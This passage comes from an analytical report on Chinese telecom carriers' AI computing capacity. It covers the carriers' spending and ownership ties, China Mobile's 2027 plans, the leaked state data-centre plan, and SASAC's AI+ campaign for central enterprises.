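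The carriers didn't need DeepSeek's permission to host R1, because the company had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, under a licence that allows anyone to run it and charge for it. R1 has 671 billion parameters, so at 8 bits each the weights take up 671 gigabytes. Two servers, each with eight of Huawei's 64-gigabyte Ascend cards, can hold one copy with room to spare, so a scattered fleet works well for running R1.

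China Telecom's cloud was already offering Alibaba's Qwen and older Zhipu models, and Chinese labs have kept publishing weights since. Everlyn and her co-authors name Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the latest strong examples. But to offer a closed model, such as the ones behind ByteDance's Doubao chatbot, a carrier would have to pass requests to the developer's servers or negotiate a copy. China Telecom and China Unicom don't break down their current totals, so the share of their customers' tokens that comes from private labs' models is unknown.

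The carriers depend on DeepSeek for future releases. DeepSeek can't withdraw models they have already downloaded, but if it stopped publishing new ones, the carriers' catalogues would soon be outdated, because a leading model stays competitive only for months.

The carriers sell DeepSeek's models, rather than the other way round, mostly because they were short of researchers rather than chips. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model underneath R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino adds 50% because he suspects that Chinese labs understate their compute. Even then, 150,000 H100-equivalents working equally efficiently could do the job in 28 hours. The carriers' scattered chips could not come near that efficiency, and V3 dates from 2024, but a training run of that size was still well within their means.

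### Who owns shares in whom

The carriers don't seem to own significant stakes in the best-known private labs. China Mobile's most important stake in an AI developer is in iFlytek, a speech-technology company that trains its own large models on Huawei chips. China Mobile bought 15% in 2012 and in recent years has held about 10%, which makes it the largest single shareholder, though iFlytek's founder controls the company.

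State money in the start-ups comes more often from cities. In March 2025 Zhipu raised at least 1.8 billion yuan from state investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. A state-backed entity also bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and got one of its three board seats, which matters more than the small share of profits. None of these investments gives a carrier any say over a lab's computers.

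Internet companies have also invested in the carriers. When the government brought outside capital into China Unicom in 2017, Tencent, Baidu, JD.com and Alibaba together bought about 13% of its Shanghai-listed company. Tencent and China Unicom later set up a joint venture in content delivery and edge computing. The internet companies have been the carriers' shareholders, partners, customers and competitors, sometimes all at the same time.

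### What the private side has and spends

In May, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported that ByteDance had increased its capital spending plan for the year, with a larger share for Chinese chips. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) puts the revised plan at about 200 billion yuan, or $30 billion. Later that month, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026) reported discussions of spending up to $70 billion in 2026, more than double the 2025 total, funded largely from a profit of about $50 billion. 凤凰网's *字节跳动获超过300亿美元巨额银行贷款* (2026), which relays a later Bloomberg story, adds that executives had discussed spending $100 billion in 2027 if business conditions stay good.

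ByteDance's talks about spending $70 billion did not commit it to doing so, but the company has since borrowed. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) reported in September that banks had offered more than $30 billion for a loan initially set at $20 billion, and at a lower margin than ByteDance paid on its 2024 loan, which suggests that lenders find the expansion credible.

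Alibaba promised in February 2025 to invest 380 billion yuan in cloud and AI over three years, or about 32 billion a quarter. According to Everlyn and colleagues, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had capital spending of $20 billion (roughly 136 billion yuan) in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the year before. All three spent more cash than they brought in, for the first time on record. By comparison, China Telecom and China Unicom together spent 56.5 billion yuan in the whole first half, including spending on phone networks.

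Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* uses satellite images to estimate that one VNET campus in Inner Mongolia has about 123,000 H100-equivalents, probably in the form of Huawei Ascend 910C chips. That is between 65% and 82% of what the three carriers together probably own. Epoch thinks ByteDance may own and use the chips, but marks this as speculative. It projects 388,000 H100-equivalents at the campus by late 2027. ByteDance is also in talks with local providers about another 5 to 6 gigawatts in the same city, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by 凤凰网. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei has about 81,000 H100-equivalents of its own at a single site near Hohhot.

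Private companies can also rent compute abroad. Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese users have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including about a million in foreign data centres that they reach over the internet. Zakaria calls the remote figure "the mother of all uncertainties" and gives a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. Epoch and ChinaTalk compare chips by their 8-bit speed rather than the 16-bit speed used for the carriers, so small differences between these totals mean little.

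### Could a landlord commandeer a tenant's chips?

The carriers could have far more compute if they were able to take over the tenants' chips in their buildings. If tenants' AI chips used a tenth of the carriers' 8 gigawatts, at the density Epoch estimates for the VNET campus (about 560 H100-equivalents per megawatt), they would amount to roughly 450,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the carriers' own. The tenth is only an assumption.

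Chinese law gives the state wide powers to requisition property. The Civil Code permits it in emergencies such as disasters and epidemics, provided that the state returns the property and pays compensation. The National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the authorities to requisition civilian equipment and premises, whoever owns or uses them, once the country has formally mobilised. The National Intelligence Law lets officers requisition communications equipment, sites and buildings when their work requires it. A peacetime AI program doesn't fit comfortably under any of these laws, but a determined leadership might requisition the compute anyway, since Chinese courts answer to the Party.

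But these powers belong to the authorities and don't depend on who owns the building. Officials could requisition a server in Alibaba's own building on the same grounds as one in a China Telecom hall. The carrier has no such power. An ordinary colocation contract lets it cut off a tenant who doesn't pay or who endangers the building, but gives it no right to use the tenant's machines. A government order might protect the carrier from a breach-of-contract claim, though other tenants would surely notice.

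Physical access gives a carrier more power over a tenant's cluster than the contract does, but mostly the power to shut it down. The carrier controls the doors, the electricity and often the network line, so it could do this within minutes. Using the cluster would be much harder, because the tenant holds the passwords and encryption keys and runs the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The carrier's engineers would have to wipe the servers, install their own system and get the internal network running again, which would probably take weeks. This would be easier with Huawei's chips, which they know well, than with an internet company's customised Nvidia cluster. The carrier would still have only the machines, without the models, data or researchers that made the tenant worth targeting.

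Beijing would find it far simpler to give the order to the tenant. ByteDance's staff could clear a training cluster and hand it to another lab in an afternoon, without anyone having to bypass its access controls, and Beijing has many ways to make ByteDance comply. This approach would also work for chips in ByteDance's own buildings or VNET's. It might even work for some of the capacity ByteDance rents abroad, where Chinese requisition orders don't apply, if the foreign owner and its government allowed it.

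A carrier has power over the chips it rents out itself. It owns many of them, runs the software that assigns them, and could move a customer off them by breaking its contract. But those customers are largely state-owned or state-run: CNPC's refineries, public hospitals, schools and city governments.

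## How fast is the state build-out growing, and what drives it?

The three carriers look set to spend about 75 billion yuan on computing in 2026, and China Mobile alone plans to spend more than 100 billion in 2027. The government has also been working on a much larger plan, worth 2 trillion yuan over five years. It was still an early draft in June 2026, and Beijing doesn't appear to have published a final version since. Most of what is known about the spending is consistent with two motives. The carriers need new income, and the government wants buyers for Chinese chips.

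### What the carriers are spending

| Carrier | Total capital spending (billion yuan) | Computing share | Computing (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, 2026 plan | 136.6 | 28% | 37.8 |
| China Unicom, 2026 plan | about 50 | about 35% | about 17.5 |
| China Telecom, 2025 actual | 80.4 | about 25% | about 20 |

These figures come from the carriers' annual results in March, as reported by Ning. The 75 billion yuan total is based on China Telecom spending as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025. It may well spend more, since its AI capacity grew by 54% in the first half of the year. But "computing" includes buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, so the amount spent on AI chips is smaller. By comparison, ByteDance alone has a capital budget of about 200 billion yuan.

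China Mobile is paying for computing by spending less on its phone network. It planned to raise computing investment by 62.4% in 2026 while cutting total capital spending by 9.5%. Its smaller "smart networks" budget was to grow by 19.8%, to 8.9 billion yuan. These figures imply that all other capital spending would fall by a quarter, from about 120 billion yuan to 90 billion. China has largely finished building its 5G network, so the company can make this cut without giving up much coverage.

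The half-year results show no surge in total spending either. China Telecom and China Unicom together spent 56.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 42% of their 2025 total. China Unicom's computing spending, which is part of that figure, rose by more than 80%.

### China Mobile's plan for 2027

On 6 November 2026, China Mobile's chairman, Chen Zhongyue, announced a much larger program at the company's network conference in Guangzhou. According to 财联社's *2027年中国移动计划算力投资逾1000亿元* (2026), the company expects to buy more than 500 billion yuan of goods and services in 2027, including over 100 billion yuan of investment in computing and over 100 billion yuan of phones and other devices. The 500 billion total can't be compared with a capital budget because it includes phones for resale, although Caixin's subheading calls all of it investment.

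The 100 billion yuan is more than two and a half times the 2026 computing budget. Some of the jump may come from a change in what is counted, because National Business Daily identifies Chen as chairman of the unlisted parent group, while the 37.8 billion is from the listed company's results. If both figures refer to the same company, its total capital spending will have to rise sharply. Keeping the total at 136.6 billion would leave less than 37 billion for everything other than computing, down from the roughly 99 billion planned for 2026. Press reports of the speech don't explain where the extra money will come from.

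Chen also said that China Mobile's AI capacity would double in each of the next two years, without giving a starting date. If the starting point is the mid-2026 total of 112.7 EFLOPS, two doublings give:

112.7 × 2 × 2 ≈ 451 EFLOPS

That is about 455,000 H100-equivalents, including chips China Mobile rents as well as those it owns. The figure would be higher if the two doublings started from the end of 2026. The company reported 92.5 EFLOPS in March and 112.7 at mid-year, a rise of 22%. Another 22% rise would bring it to about 137 EFLOPS at the end of 2026, and two doublings would then bring it to about 550 at the end of 2028. TelecomTV's *China turns to telcos to manage $295bn AI infrastructure plan* mentions an earlier aim of only tripling capacity by 2028, so China Mobile seems to have raised its target.

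If China Mobile quadruples its capacity in two years, it will do little more than keep pace with the country. National capacity grew by 177% in the year to June 2026 and by 19% in the third quarter. If the third-quarter rate continues, national capacity will double each year and China Mobile's share will stay at about 5%.

China Mobile's share of national compute would rise only if other companies slowed down. China Daily reports that the industry ministry's new five-year plan for the sector aims for 9,800 EFLOPS nationally by the end of 2030, which would require growth of about 40% a year from mid-2026. At that rate, China would have about 5,000 EFLOPS at the end of 2028, and China Mobile would have 9–11% of it. The target looks cautious, however, because the country would reach it in 2028 at the third quarter's pace.

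### Seven very large parks

China Mobile began building three gigawatt-class computing parks in 2026 and plans to start two more in 2027, for a total of seven. "Gigawatt-class" seems to describe a park's eventual size, since Caixin quotes Chen as expecting the three new parks to deliver a combined 1.5 gigawatts. Chen also said the company had built a 170,000-square-metre computing hub in Zhongwei, in the north-western region of Ningxia, in only three months.

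The parks have far more room than China Mobile's own chips are likely to need. Two doublings from the mid-2026 total would add about 341,000 H100-equivalents, which would use about 0.6 gigawatts at the density Epoch AI estimated for the VNET campus in Inner Mongolia (560 H100-equivalents per megawatt). If the new chips were as slow as the average chip in Xining, they would need more than 4 gigawatts, but a company buying in 2027 should be able to get much better ones.

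The rest of the space is probably for tenants, who would install much of the hardware. China Daily reported in September that the "contracted scale" of China Mobile's AI data centres exceeded 7 gigawatts, which likely means customers have signed up for the space. China Mobile's AI data-centre revenue was at most about 2.7 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, so most of those contracts must be for halls that are not yet in use. China Telecom wants the same customers, and its general manager calls it the country's largest provider of AI data-centre services (China Daily, *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus*, 2026).

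Chips owned by tenants don't meet the first criterion for consolidation, common ownership. The parks could still matter for the second, site size. A full gigawatt at the VNET density would hold about 560,000 H100-equivalents, nearly three times what a frontier training run now uses. No carrier has had a site close to that size. Whether China Mobile gets one depends on how much of a park it fills with its own chips, which Chen didn't specify.

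### The 2 trillion yuan draft

The government's plan is part of a program called the Six Networks. In April 2026 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for faster work on networks for water, electricity, computing, telecommunications, underground city pipes and logistics. The computing network is supposed to connect data centres across the country so that customers can buy computing power much as they buy electricity. CCTV's finance channel reported in June that the NDRC expected investment in the six networks and related fields to exceed 7 trillion yuan in 2026. TelecomTV gives 7 trillion as the size of the whole program, which would be far too low if CCTV is right.

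On 9 June, Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) described the computing part in detail, relying on unnamed people familiar with it. The main points were:

- Spending: about 2 trillion yuan over five years on data centres, not counting what private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent spend. Work on the power grid could bring the total to at least 5 trillion.
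- Operators: state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the sites and make sure they are connected.
- Technology: at least 80% would come from Chinese suppliers, including Huawei.
- Timing: scattered data centres would form one connected network by 2028.
- Funding: mainly sovereign debt, including special government bonds that usually run for more than ten years, and state funds for strategic industries. Bank loans and private capital would supplement these.

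Bloomberg's sources also said the plan was in "early discussions" and could change. The NDRC, the finance ministry and the two carriers did not respond to requests for comment.

The draft plan would cost 400 billion yuan a year, far more than the carriers could pay themselves. That is more than five times what all three spend on computing and about one and a half times their total capital budgets. The bonds would also have to be large relative to the 1.3 trillion yuan of ultra-long special bonds that Beijing issued for all purposes in 2025.

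The 80% rule is looser than existing official guidance, which Reuters reported in 2025 required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. A national average of 80% might allow for older sites, or for equipment other than AI chips.

### Did Beijing adopt it?

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have publicly adopted the plan for the computing network. It adopted plans for two of the other networks, logistics in August and telecommunications in November. In each case, named ministries jointly issued a document, approved by the State Council, that set goals for 2030.

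But officials have kept working on it. At an NDRC meeting on 19 August, they discussed a "2+3+N" arrangement for coordinating the computing, power and telecommunications networks, made up of the two national grid companies, the three carriers and any number of computing firms. The three carriers would include China Unicom, which Bloomberg did not name. The State Council discussed the computing network on 11 September. At another NDRC meeting on 5 November, officials were still telling ministries and SASAC to coordinate their plans for the six networks and speed up supporting policies.

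Parts of the draft are appearing in other documents. The November telecommunications plan calls for a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing power, which is close to the connected network Bloomberg described. Some financing is also available, though it is not sovereign debt. Economic Information Daily reported in September that Bank of China and its partners would provide the computing industry with at least 300 billion yuan in financing by 2030, supporting at least 100 major AI data-centre projects.

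In May 2025 the industry ministry had already set 2028 as the date for basically connecting the country's public computing resources under common standards. Bloomberg's sources may have been repeating that goal when they gave the 2028 date, so TelecomTV's reading that Beijing had brought a 2030 goal forward by two years is doubtful.

In public, officials have emphasized markets more than the leak suggests. On 18 June, nine days after Bloomberg's story, NDRC spokeswoman Li Chao told a press conference that market forces would play the decisive role in building the computing network. At its September meeting, the State Council also called for better use of market mechanisms and for supporting companies in pursuing "resource integration". Xinhua's report of the meeting lists that phrase alongside innovation and wider use of computing, and a company chairman quoted in the report takes it to mean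 working more closely with suppliers and customers, which suggests it was not a call to merge the carriers' fleets.

The carriers also do not run the program's showpiece, a centre in Zhengzhou. The NDRC pointed to the centre, which has 60,000 Chinese AI chips in operation, at a press conference on 31 July, as 刘 (2026) reported in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*. It is the core site of the national "supercomputing internet", and its operator is connected to Sugon, a computer maker with roots in the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

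### Two trillion or four?

At the same press conference, another NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, gave a figure of 4 trillion yuan, twice Bloomberg's. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reported that computing networks are expected to draw this amount in new direct investment in 2026–2030, mainly from enterprises.

In the Chinese account of the press conference, Jiang attributes the 4 trillion to an estimate by unnamed "relevant institutions", a detail the English report omits. For the power grid and underground pipes, by contrast, he gives amounts that the country plans to invest. So the 4 trillion is an outside forecast that an official quoted, rather than a spending commitment.

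The numbers are easiest to reconcile if Bloomberg's 2 trillion is the state's half of the 4 trillion and the other half comes from private companies. This is compatible with "mainly from enterprises", because China Mobile is an enterprise even when the state supplies its capital.

Private spending already looks too high for that, though. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent about 136 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026. Four quarters at that rate, plus ByteDance's budget of about 200 billion, come to 744 billion a year, or 3.7 trillion over five years, which is nearly the whole 4 trillion. Some of that money goes abroad or to things other than data centres, but probably less than half. More likely, the two figures cover different things, or the institutions behind the 4 trillion underestimated private spending. Either way, Jiang's figure is poor evidence of whether Beijing kept or dropped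 the 2 trillion yuan plan.

The industry ministry's five-year plan gives a third figure, 3.8 trillion yuan by the end of 2030. That figure covers information infrastructure in general, presumably including mobile and fibre networks.

### Three explanations

The carriers may just be replacing income they are losing. China Mobile's communications revenue fell by 5.7% in the first half of 2026, and none of the three carriers increased its total revenue by even 1% in 2025. Ning describes the three as turning from networks to computing as their revenue growth slows, and Li (2026), in *China Mobile's US$75 billion 2027 procurement plan signals a seismic shift*, sees China Mobile moving away from conventional telecom services. Guang Yang of Omdia comes closer to the income argument, telling Tomás that the national plan could bring the carriers new revenue, but also "a heavy capex burden".

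Industrial policy may also drive the build-out, because the government wants AI in every part of the economy and a guaranteed market for Chinese chips. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence takes this view and expects the economy as a whole to benefit most from the 2 trillion yuan plan, with suppliers such as Huawei gaining more than the private AI companies. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester also expects wide benefits, including cheaper computing for banks, factories and hospitals. A simpler motive is economic stimulus. Xinhua describes the Six Networks as part of an effort to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth, which helps explain why the program covers drains as well as AI data centres.

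The last explanation is that Beijing is preparing for a national AI program and wants the machines under state control beforehand. The Jamestown Foundation's argument that state institutions, labs and companies are already mobilising around AGI lends this some support, although it was published eight months before Bloomberg's story. The Cairo Review's "strategic exoskeleton" is a milder version, in which the state builds the infrastructure and leaves research to private labs.

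The three explanations lead to different expectations:

| | Replacing phone income | Industrial policy | National AI program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Carriers, from their own budgets | Carriers, banks and the state, even at poor returns | The state, with little regard to returns |
| Which chips | Those that customers want | Chinese, from many makers | The best available, with one type per large site |
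| Where | Near customers or cheap power | In every province | At a few very large sites |
| Who uses them | Anyone who pays | Hospitals, factories, small firms | One or a few labs, with capacity kept off the market |

### Which evidence separates them

The 2026 budgets favour the first explanation. China Mobile moved money from one business to another and cut its total budget, as a company does when its income limits its spending. Its new business is still too small to make up for the fall in communications revenue. In the first half of 2026, China Mobile's revenue excluding computing and AI services was about 436 billion yuan. If handsets and other products made up about 75 billion of that, roughly as in the year before, communications revenue was about 361 billion, and its 5.7% fall amounted to about 22 billion. Data-centre and intelligent computing revenue together rose by only about 5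 billion.

The 2027 budget is harder to justify on income alone. At the prices China Mobile earned in the first half of 2026, a second fleet as large as its current one would bring in about 10.6 billion yuan a year. If that fleet cost 100 billion yuan, the company would need more than nine years to earn the money back, even before paying for power and staff, and AI chips are usually out of date after about five years. The real prospects are better, since part of the money will presumably go into buildings and power supplies that last for decades and earn rent from tenants. Still, a company seeking only profit would probably spend more slowly. Chen seems aware of the problem, as he told the conference that computing projects should be judged by their output as well as by the investment.

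The carriers keep buying Chinese chips even though customers find them harder to use, which points to industrial policy. American export controls limit the carriers' choice, but Beijing's own rules also push them toward Chinese chips. Bloomberg noted in June that Nvidia had not begun delivering its H200 chip to China even though Washington had agreed to allow the sales, and took this as a sign of Beijing's growing confidence in Chinese chips. According to 南方财经's *中国移动计划2027年继续加大算力投资* (2026), China Mobile also plans to invest more in other companies in 2027, including makers of chips and AI models, which a phone company looking for rental income has little need to do.

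The variety of chips is evidence against a single national program. China Unicom says its scheduling platform works with 30 kinds of Chinese chip. This variety suits a government that wants many chipmakers to survive, but it makes it harder to assemble one enormous training cluster. The planned customers also suggest a policy of spreading AI widely. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 companies have registered on the state's online marketplace for computing power, where over 200 providers sell.

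The gigawatt parks are the best evidence for a national program, but their size has two possible explanations. A state preparing for frontier training would want sites this large, and so would a landlord hoping to attract ByteDance, which rents hundreds of megawatts at a time. When Bloomberg's story came out, shares in the private landlords GDS and VNET rose by as much as 12% and 17% in early trading, which suggests that investors expected a boom for commercial data centres and did not expect the state to displace private landlords.

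Industrial policy and the carriers' need for income therefore explain most of the visible build-out. The carriers want a growing business and the government wants customers for Huawei and its smaller rivals, so the build-out serves both. A national program isn't needed to explain it, but the early stages of one might look much the same, because a data centre built for hospitals and factories can later serve an AI lab.

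The difference should start to show in China Mobile's accounts for 2027 and 2028. Intelligent computing earned about $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour in the first half of 2026. If revenue keeps pace with capacity as capacity doubles, the chips are going to paying customers. A sharp fall in hourly revenue per chip would be harder to interpret, since idle chips and subsidised prices would cause one too. The fall would be more suspicious if the company also reported that its chips were busy, kept its prices steady and did not say who was using the chips.

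## What has the state-assets regulator told central enterprises to do about AI?

SASAC has told central enterprises to use AI throughout their businesses, share industrial data, build models for their own industries and invest more in computing. In its public statements on the campaign, SASAC doesn't mention AGI or a shared frontier training run, or require any company to give up its chips. It strongly influences what the companies build, but there is little sign that it decides who uses the machines afterwards.

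### From the first meeting to the five-year plan

The AI+ special action began at a meeting in Beijing on 19 February 2024. *SOEs' AI push may transform industries* (Zhong, 2024) reports that SASAC told central enterprises to concentrate resources "in the most needed and advantageous areas" and to speed up work on a number of intelligent computing centres. It also wanted better datasets and more use of innovation platforms that several of them share.

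SASAC's campaign applies only to the companies it supervises. The State Council later adopted an economy-wide policy with almost the same name, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025).

SASAC held its second AI+ meeting on 19 February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. Global Times' *China's central SOEs forge ahead 'AI+' transformation* (2025) reports that SASAC told companies to master "root technologies", the basic ones that others depend on, and to focus on large language models. SASAC also told them to prioritize AI in their own five-year plans for 2026–2030. By then more than 20 central enterprises had adopted DeepSeek's models, including Sinopec, the nuclear operator CGN and the carmaker Dongfeng. State media presented their use of a private lab's models as progress for the AI+ campaign.

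At the press conference of 28 January 2026, SASAC's vice-chairman Pang Xiaogang promised a dedicated AI strategy for central enterprises up to 2030. The third yearly meeting followed on 10 February. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reports that SASAC asked for more urgency, more investment in computing power and closer coordination between computing and electricity supply.

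The new round announced in May 2026 focused less on large models. *Central SOEs urged to ramp up digital efforts* (Ren, 2026) reports that SASAC wanted to speed up the companies' digital conversion and guide them in developing smart factories. On 30 June the Party appointed Cheng Fubo, a former aircraft-industry executive, to head SASAC. The campaign continued under him, and in July SASAC released a second batch of recommended AI uses.

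### The three roles

SASAC sums up its demands in three roles, which it was already using in March 2025. 文馨 (2025), in *央企深入推进“AI+”专项行动*, gives the Chinese wording. Central enterprises are to be:

- an important supplier (重要供给者) of national intelligent computing infrastructure
- an important problem-solver (重要破题者) in bringing AI to other industries
- an important organiser (重要组织者) of the systematic development of industry

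The word "important" in the first role leaves room for other suppliers. SASAC doesn't ask central enterprises to become the only owners of AI compute, or even the main ones. The Chinese word for the second role, usually translated as "enabler" or "promoter", suggests someone who takes on a new problem first and works out how to approach it. For example, an oil company that gets AI working in a refinery gives other companies something to copy.

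In the third role, SASAC wants large companies to act as "chain leaders" (链长), which bring together an industry's suppliers, customers and researchers. Its planning chief, Dai Xi, used the term in remarks reported in *央企“AI+”专项行动落地百个标杆场景* (陈琳, 2026). A chain leader can decide what it buys and set up joint projects but, despite the title, it doesn't own the other companies or control their equipment.

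### What the companies have to do

The tasks fall into four groups. SASAC presented the results in the table at a press conference on 28 September 2026, according to 陈琳 and Xinhua.

| | What SASAC asks for | Results by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Find valuable uses for AI and open them to outside partners | 100 model cases in 20 industries |
| Data | Build good industrial datasets and share them | Over 1,000 datasets in four shared collections: energy, transport, low-carbon and finance |
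| Models | Improve the state companies' general models and build specialised ones on top | Over 100 industry models |
| Compute | Invest more, build clusters with Chinese chips, coordinate with power supply | Six 10,000-card clusters of Chinese chips in operation |

SASAC gives the most attention to applications. It counted more than 500 AI uses in March 2025 and over 1,000 by January 2026, and has since begun selecting the best ones. At a Party committee meeting on 20 July 2026, SASAC said that showcase applications should "pull along" improvements in models and computing power (朱雨蒙, 2026, *国务院国资委：要推动中央企业“AI+”专项行动走深走实*). A frontier program would more likely start by gathering compute to build a better model and leave applications for later.

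Data is the resource SASAC most clearly wants companies to share. It has organised the four collections across companies, and China Mobile runs a "trusted data space" where state-owned companies can exchange data under agreed rules. According to Ren, its Chengdu hub has 1,675 PFLOPS of AI compute for analysis and model training. That is roughly 1,700 H100-equivalents, or about 1.5% of the capacity China Mobile reports.

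The six clusters are modest progress on the compute task. Even if each had 10,000 chips as fast as an H100, the total would be 60,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what a frontier training run now uses. The count of six looks low, because China Telecom alone reports four such clusters and China Mobile reports several. SASAC may not be counting clusters that use foreign chips.

Growth has still been fast. China Services Info's *Central SOEs make strides in AI and quantum tech* quotes SASAC as saying in March 2026 that the AI compute built by central enterprises had expanded 17 times in two years, about as long as its campaign had been running. The campaign was not the only cause, because the carriers also needed a new source of income.

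### Does SASAC want the compute pooled?

SASAC came closest to a training mandate in spring 2025, when an official in its planning bureau told the People's Daily that the three carriers must be deeply involved in building "training grounds" (训练场) and supply compute for training more complex AI models (李心萍, 2025, *“人工智能+”，央企咋布局？*). The official also wanted central enterprises' own models to get better at complex reasoning and cheaper to run. So SASAC sees the carriers as hosts for serious training, but the official spoke of models in the plural and named no joint project or single lab that should get the capacity.

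In these texts, "general" describes a language model with many uses and does not indicate an AGI program. Dai, for example, described a "general base plus industry models" (通用基座+行业模型) system, in which companies adapt China Telecom's Xingchen or China Mobile's Jiutian to jobs such as designing trains.

The industry ministry's *算力互联互通行动计划*, an action plan for connecting computing resources, is the clearest official plan for connecting compute. It called for China's leading computing companies to connect their "public" capacity by 2026. The ministry wants to match supply and demand across owners, chip types and regions, with the market leading and the government helping. Each company would still own its chips and, unless other rules changed that, decide what to sell.

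SASAC's own shared computing pool is tiny. In July 2025 it launched the Huanxin Community, an open platform for AI models, data and computing. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Innovation platform for smart tech launched* (2025) describes China Mobile as the platform's leader, and businesses, universities and individual developers can use it. Xinhua's *China's central SOEs launch embodied intelligence consortium* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the platform offered free access to 2,200 Chinese AI cards. If those cards match the average one in Xining, together they are equivalent to about 360 H100s.

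### What "intensive use" means

*Central SOEs key engines of 'AI Plus' industrial push* (Zhong, 2026) quotes Pang as calling for "efficient, intensive use" of communication networks, the national computing network and clusters of Chinese chips. "Intensive" almost certainly translates 集约 (jíyuē), a standard term in economic policy for getting more out of fewer, better-organised resources, as opposed to growing by using more land, money and energy. The English word could instead suggest running the clusters at full capacity, perhaps on one very large job.

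The government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, an action plan for greener data centres, shows what "intensive" means for computing. It called for small, scattered and inefficient data centres to become "intensive" and efficient through better equipment, closures that offset new construction, and reorganisation. It set a national target of filling at least 60% of rack space by the end of 2025. As a rule, a city was not to plan new large data centres if it had one that was still less than half full after a year.

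Intensive use therefore involves some consolidation, since it favours fewer and larger sites, which would help with the second test, site size. But its purpose is to save energy and avoid half-empty buildings, and a well-filled site can serve a thousand small customers as easily as one large lab.

### How an order takes effect

SASAC has several ways to make companies follow a campaign, and most of them work through managers' careers and companies' budgets.

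Performance scoring is SASAC's most direct means of influence. SASAC appraises each company's leaders, and the results affect their pay and prospects. It tailors the scoring to each company (中国证券报, 2026) and can also attach points to a campaign. In November 2026, 第一财经 reported that progress on state-enterprise reform would keep adding or subtracting points, and that inspectors and auditors would also check that progress. Reform covers much more than AI, so the AI+ campaign may not carry points of its own.

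SASAC can also soften the profit target that would normally discourage a carrier from giving compute away. *国资国企改革深化提升行动进入冲刺阶段* (环球网, 2025) reports that vice-chairman Li Zhen told a meeting in June 2025 that companies or projects in strategic emerging industries could have a period in which losses don't count against them. He also wanted such work judged over longer periods. If SASAC applied this to a carrier's AI clusters, the carrier could run them at a loss for years without hurting its managers' scores.

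Managers below the top level work under fixed-term contracts with performance goals, and Jiang reports that in July 2026 SASAC called for stricter enforcement of the rewards and penalties in these contracts. The Party picks the heads of the three carriers, so an executive who ignored a clear political priority would risk their position as well as their bonus.

Budgets matter even more for building compute. The companies mostly spend their own money, but SASAC organises their investment around national priorities. Xinhua reports that central enterprises planned to invest about 2 trillion yuan in the Six Networks in 2026. This figure is separate from the 2 trillion yuan in the leaked plan Bloomberg reported, which was for data centres alone.

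At the annual meeting of central-enterprise heads in December 2025, Premier Li Qiang also told the companies to build new kinds of infrastructure "moderately ahead" of need (China Information News, 2025). If its AI data halls are half empty, a carrier can therefore cite his instruction to justify having built them.

Xinhua's *China's SOEs administered by central government expand R&D investment* (2026) reports that central enterprises spent 1.1 trillion yuan on research in 2025, or 2.86% of their revenue. That money is spread across fields from drilling to vaccines, and SASAC does not control it as a single fund. SASAC also sets up "innovation consortia" of companies and research institutes, each to work on a defined technical problem that no company can solve alone. Jiang reports that SASAC began forming nine more consortia in the first half of 2026.

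SASAC can also monitor its companies through a digital supervision system, which 中国证券报 describes as tracking their production, operations and cash flows in real time. SASAC says it uses the system to spot risks early and doesn't interfere in daily business. The system could show SASAC that a carrier had bought 10,000 chips, but it wouldn't by itself let SASAC move a computing job onto them.

### Orders and encouragement

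Much of the campaign's language is encouragement. SASAC asks companies to "enhance their sense of urgency", "deepen" their cooperation or seize opportunities, and it would be hard to tell whether a company had failed to do these things. 第一财经 reports that in July 2026 SASAC's Party committee told central enterprises to develop new industries in ways that suit each company (因企制宜), which gives them wide discretion.

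The State Council's national initiative sets the best-known numerical targets, which call for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Ren quotes Li Jin of the China Enterprise Research Institute, who thinks central enterprises are the group most likely to approach the 2027 target. Nothing in the sources indicates that SASAC has turned this national target into a quota for each company.

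The firmest commitments are probably in the new five-year plan for central enterprises. At the September press conference, Pang said the plan's "rigid constraints" (刚性约束) were now stronger. He described 106 industrial development actions and a chain of control from the plan to yearly programs, individual projects and evaluation. Once SASAC turns an AI goal into a funded project with a deadline, a company can't easily treat it as advice. In Xinhua's account, though, Pang did not say how many of the 106 actions involve AI. The account presents the six clusters as already achieved and includes no target for more.

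SASAC doesn't generally publish the targets it sets for individual companies. It could have given each carrier a compute target, or told one to reserve capacity for a particular lab, without announcing it. So the public texts are better evidence of the campaign's general direction than of the specific instructions each carrier has received.

### What companies outside telecoms did

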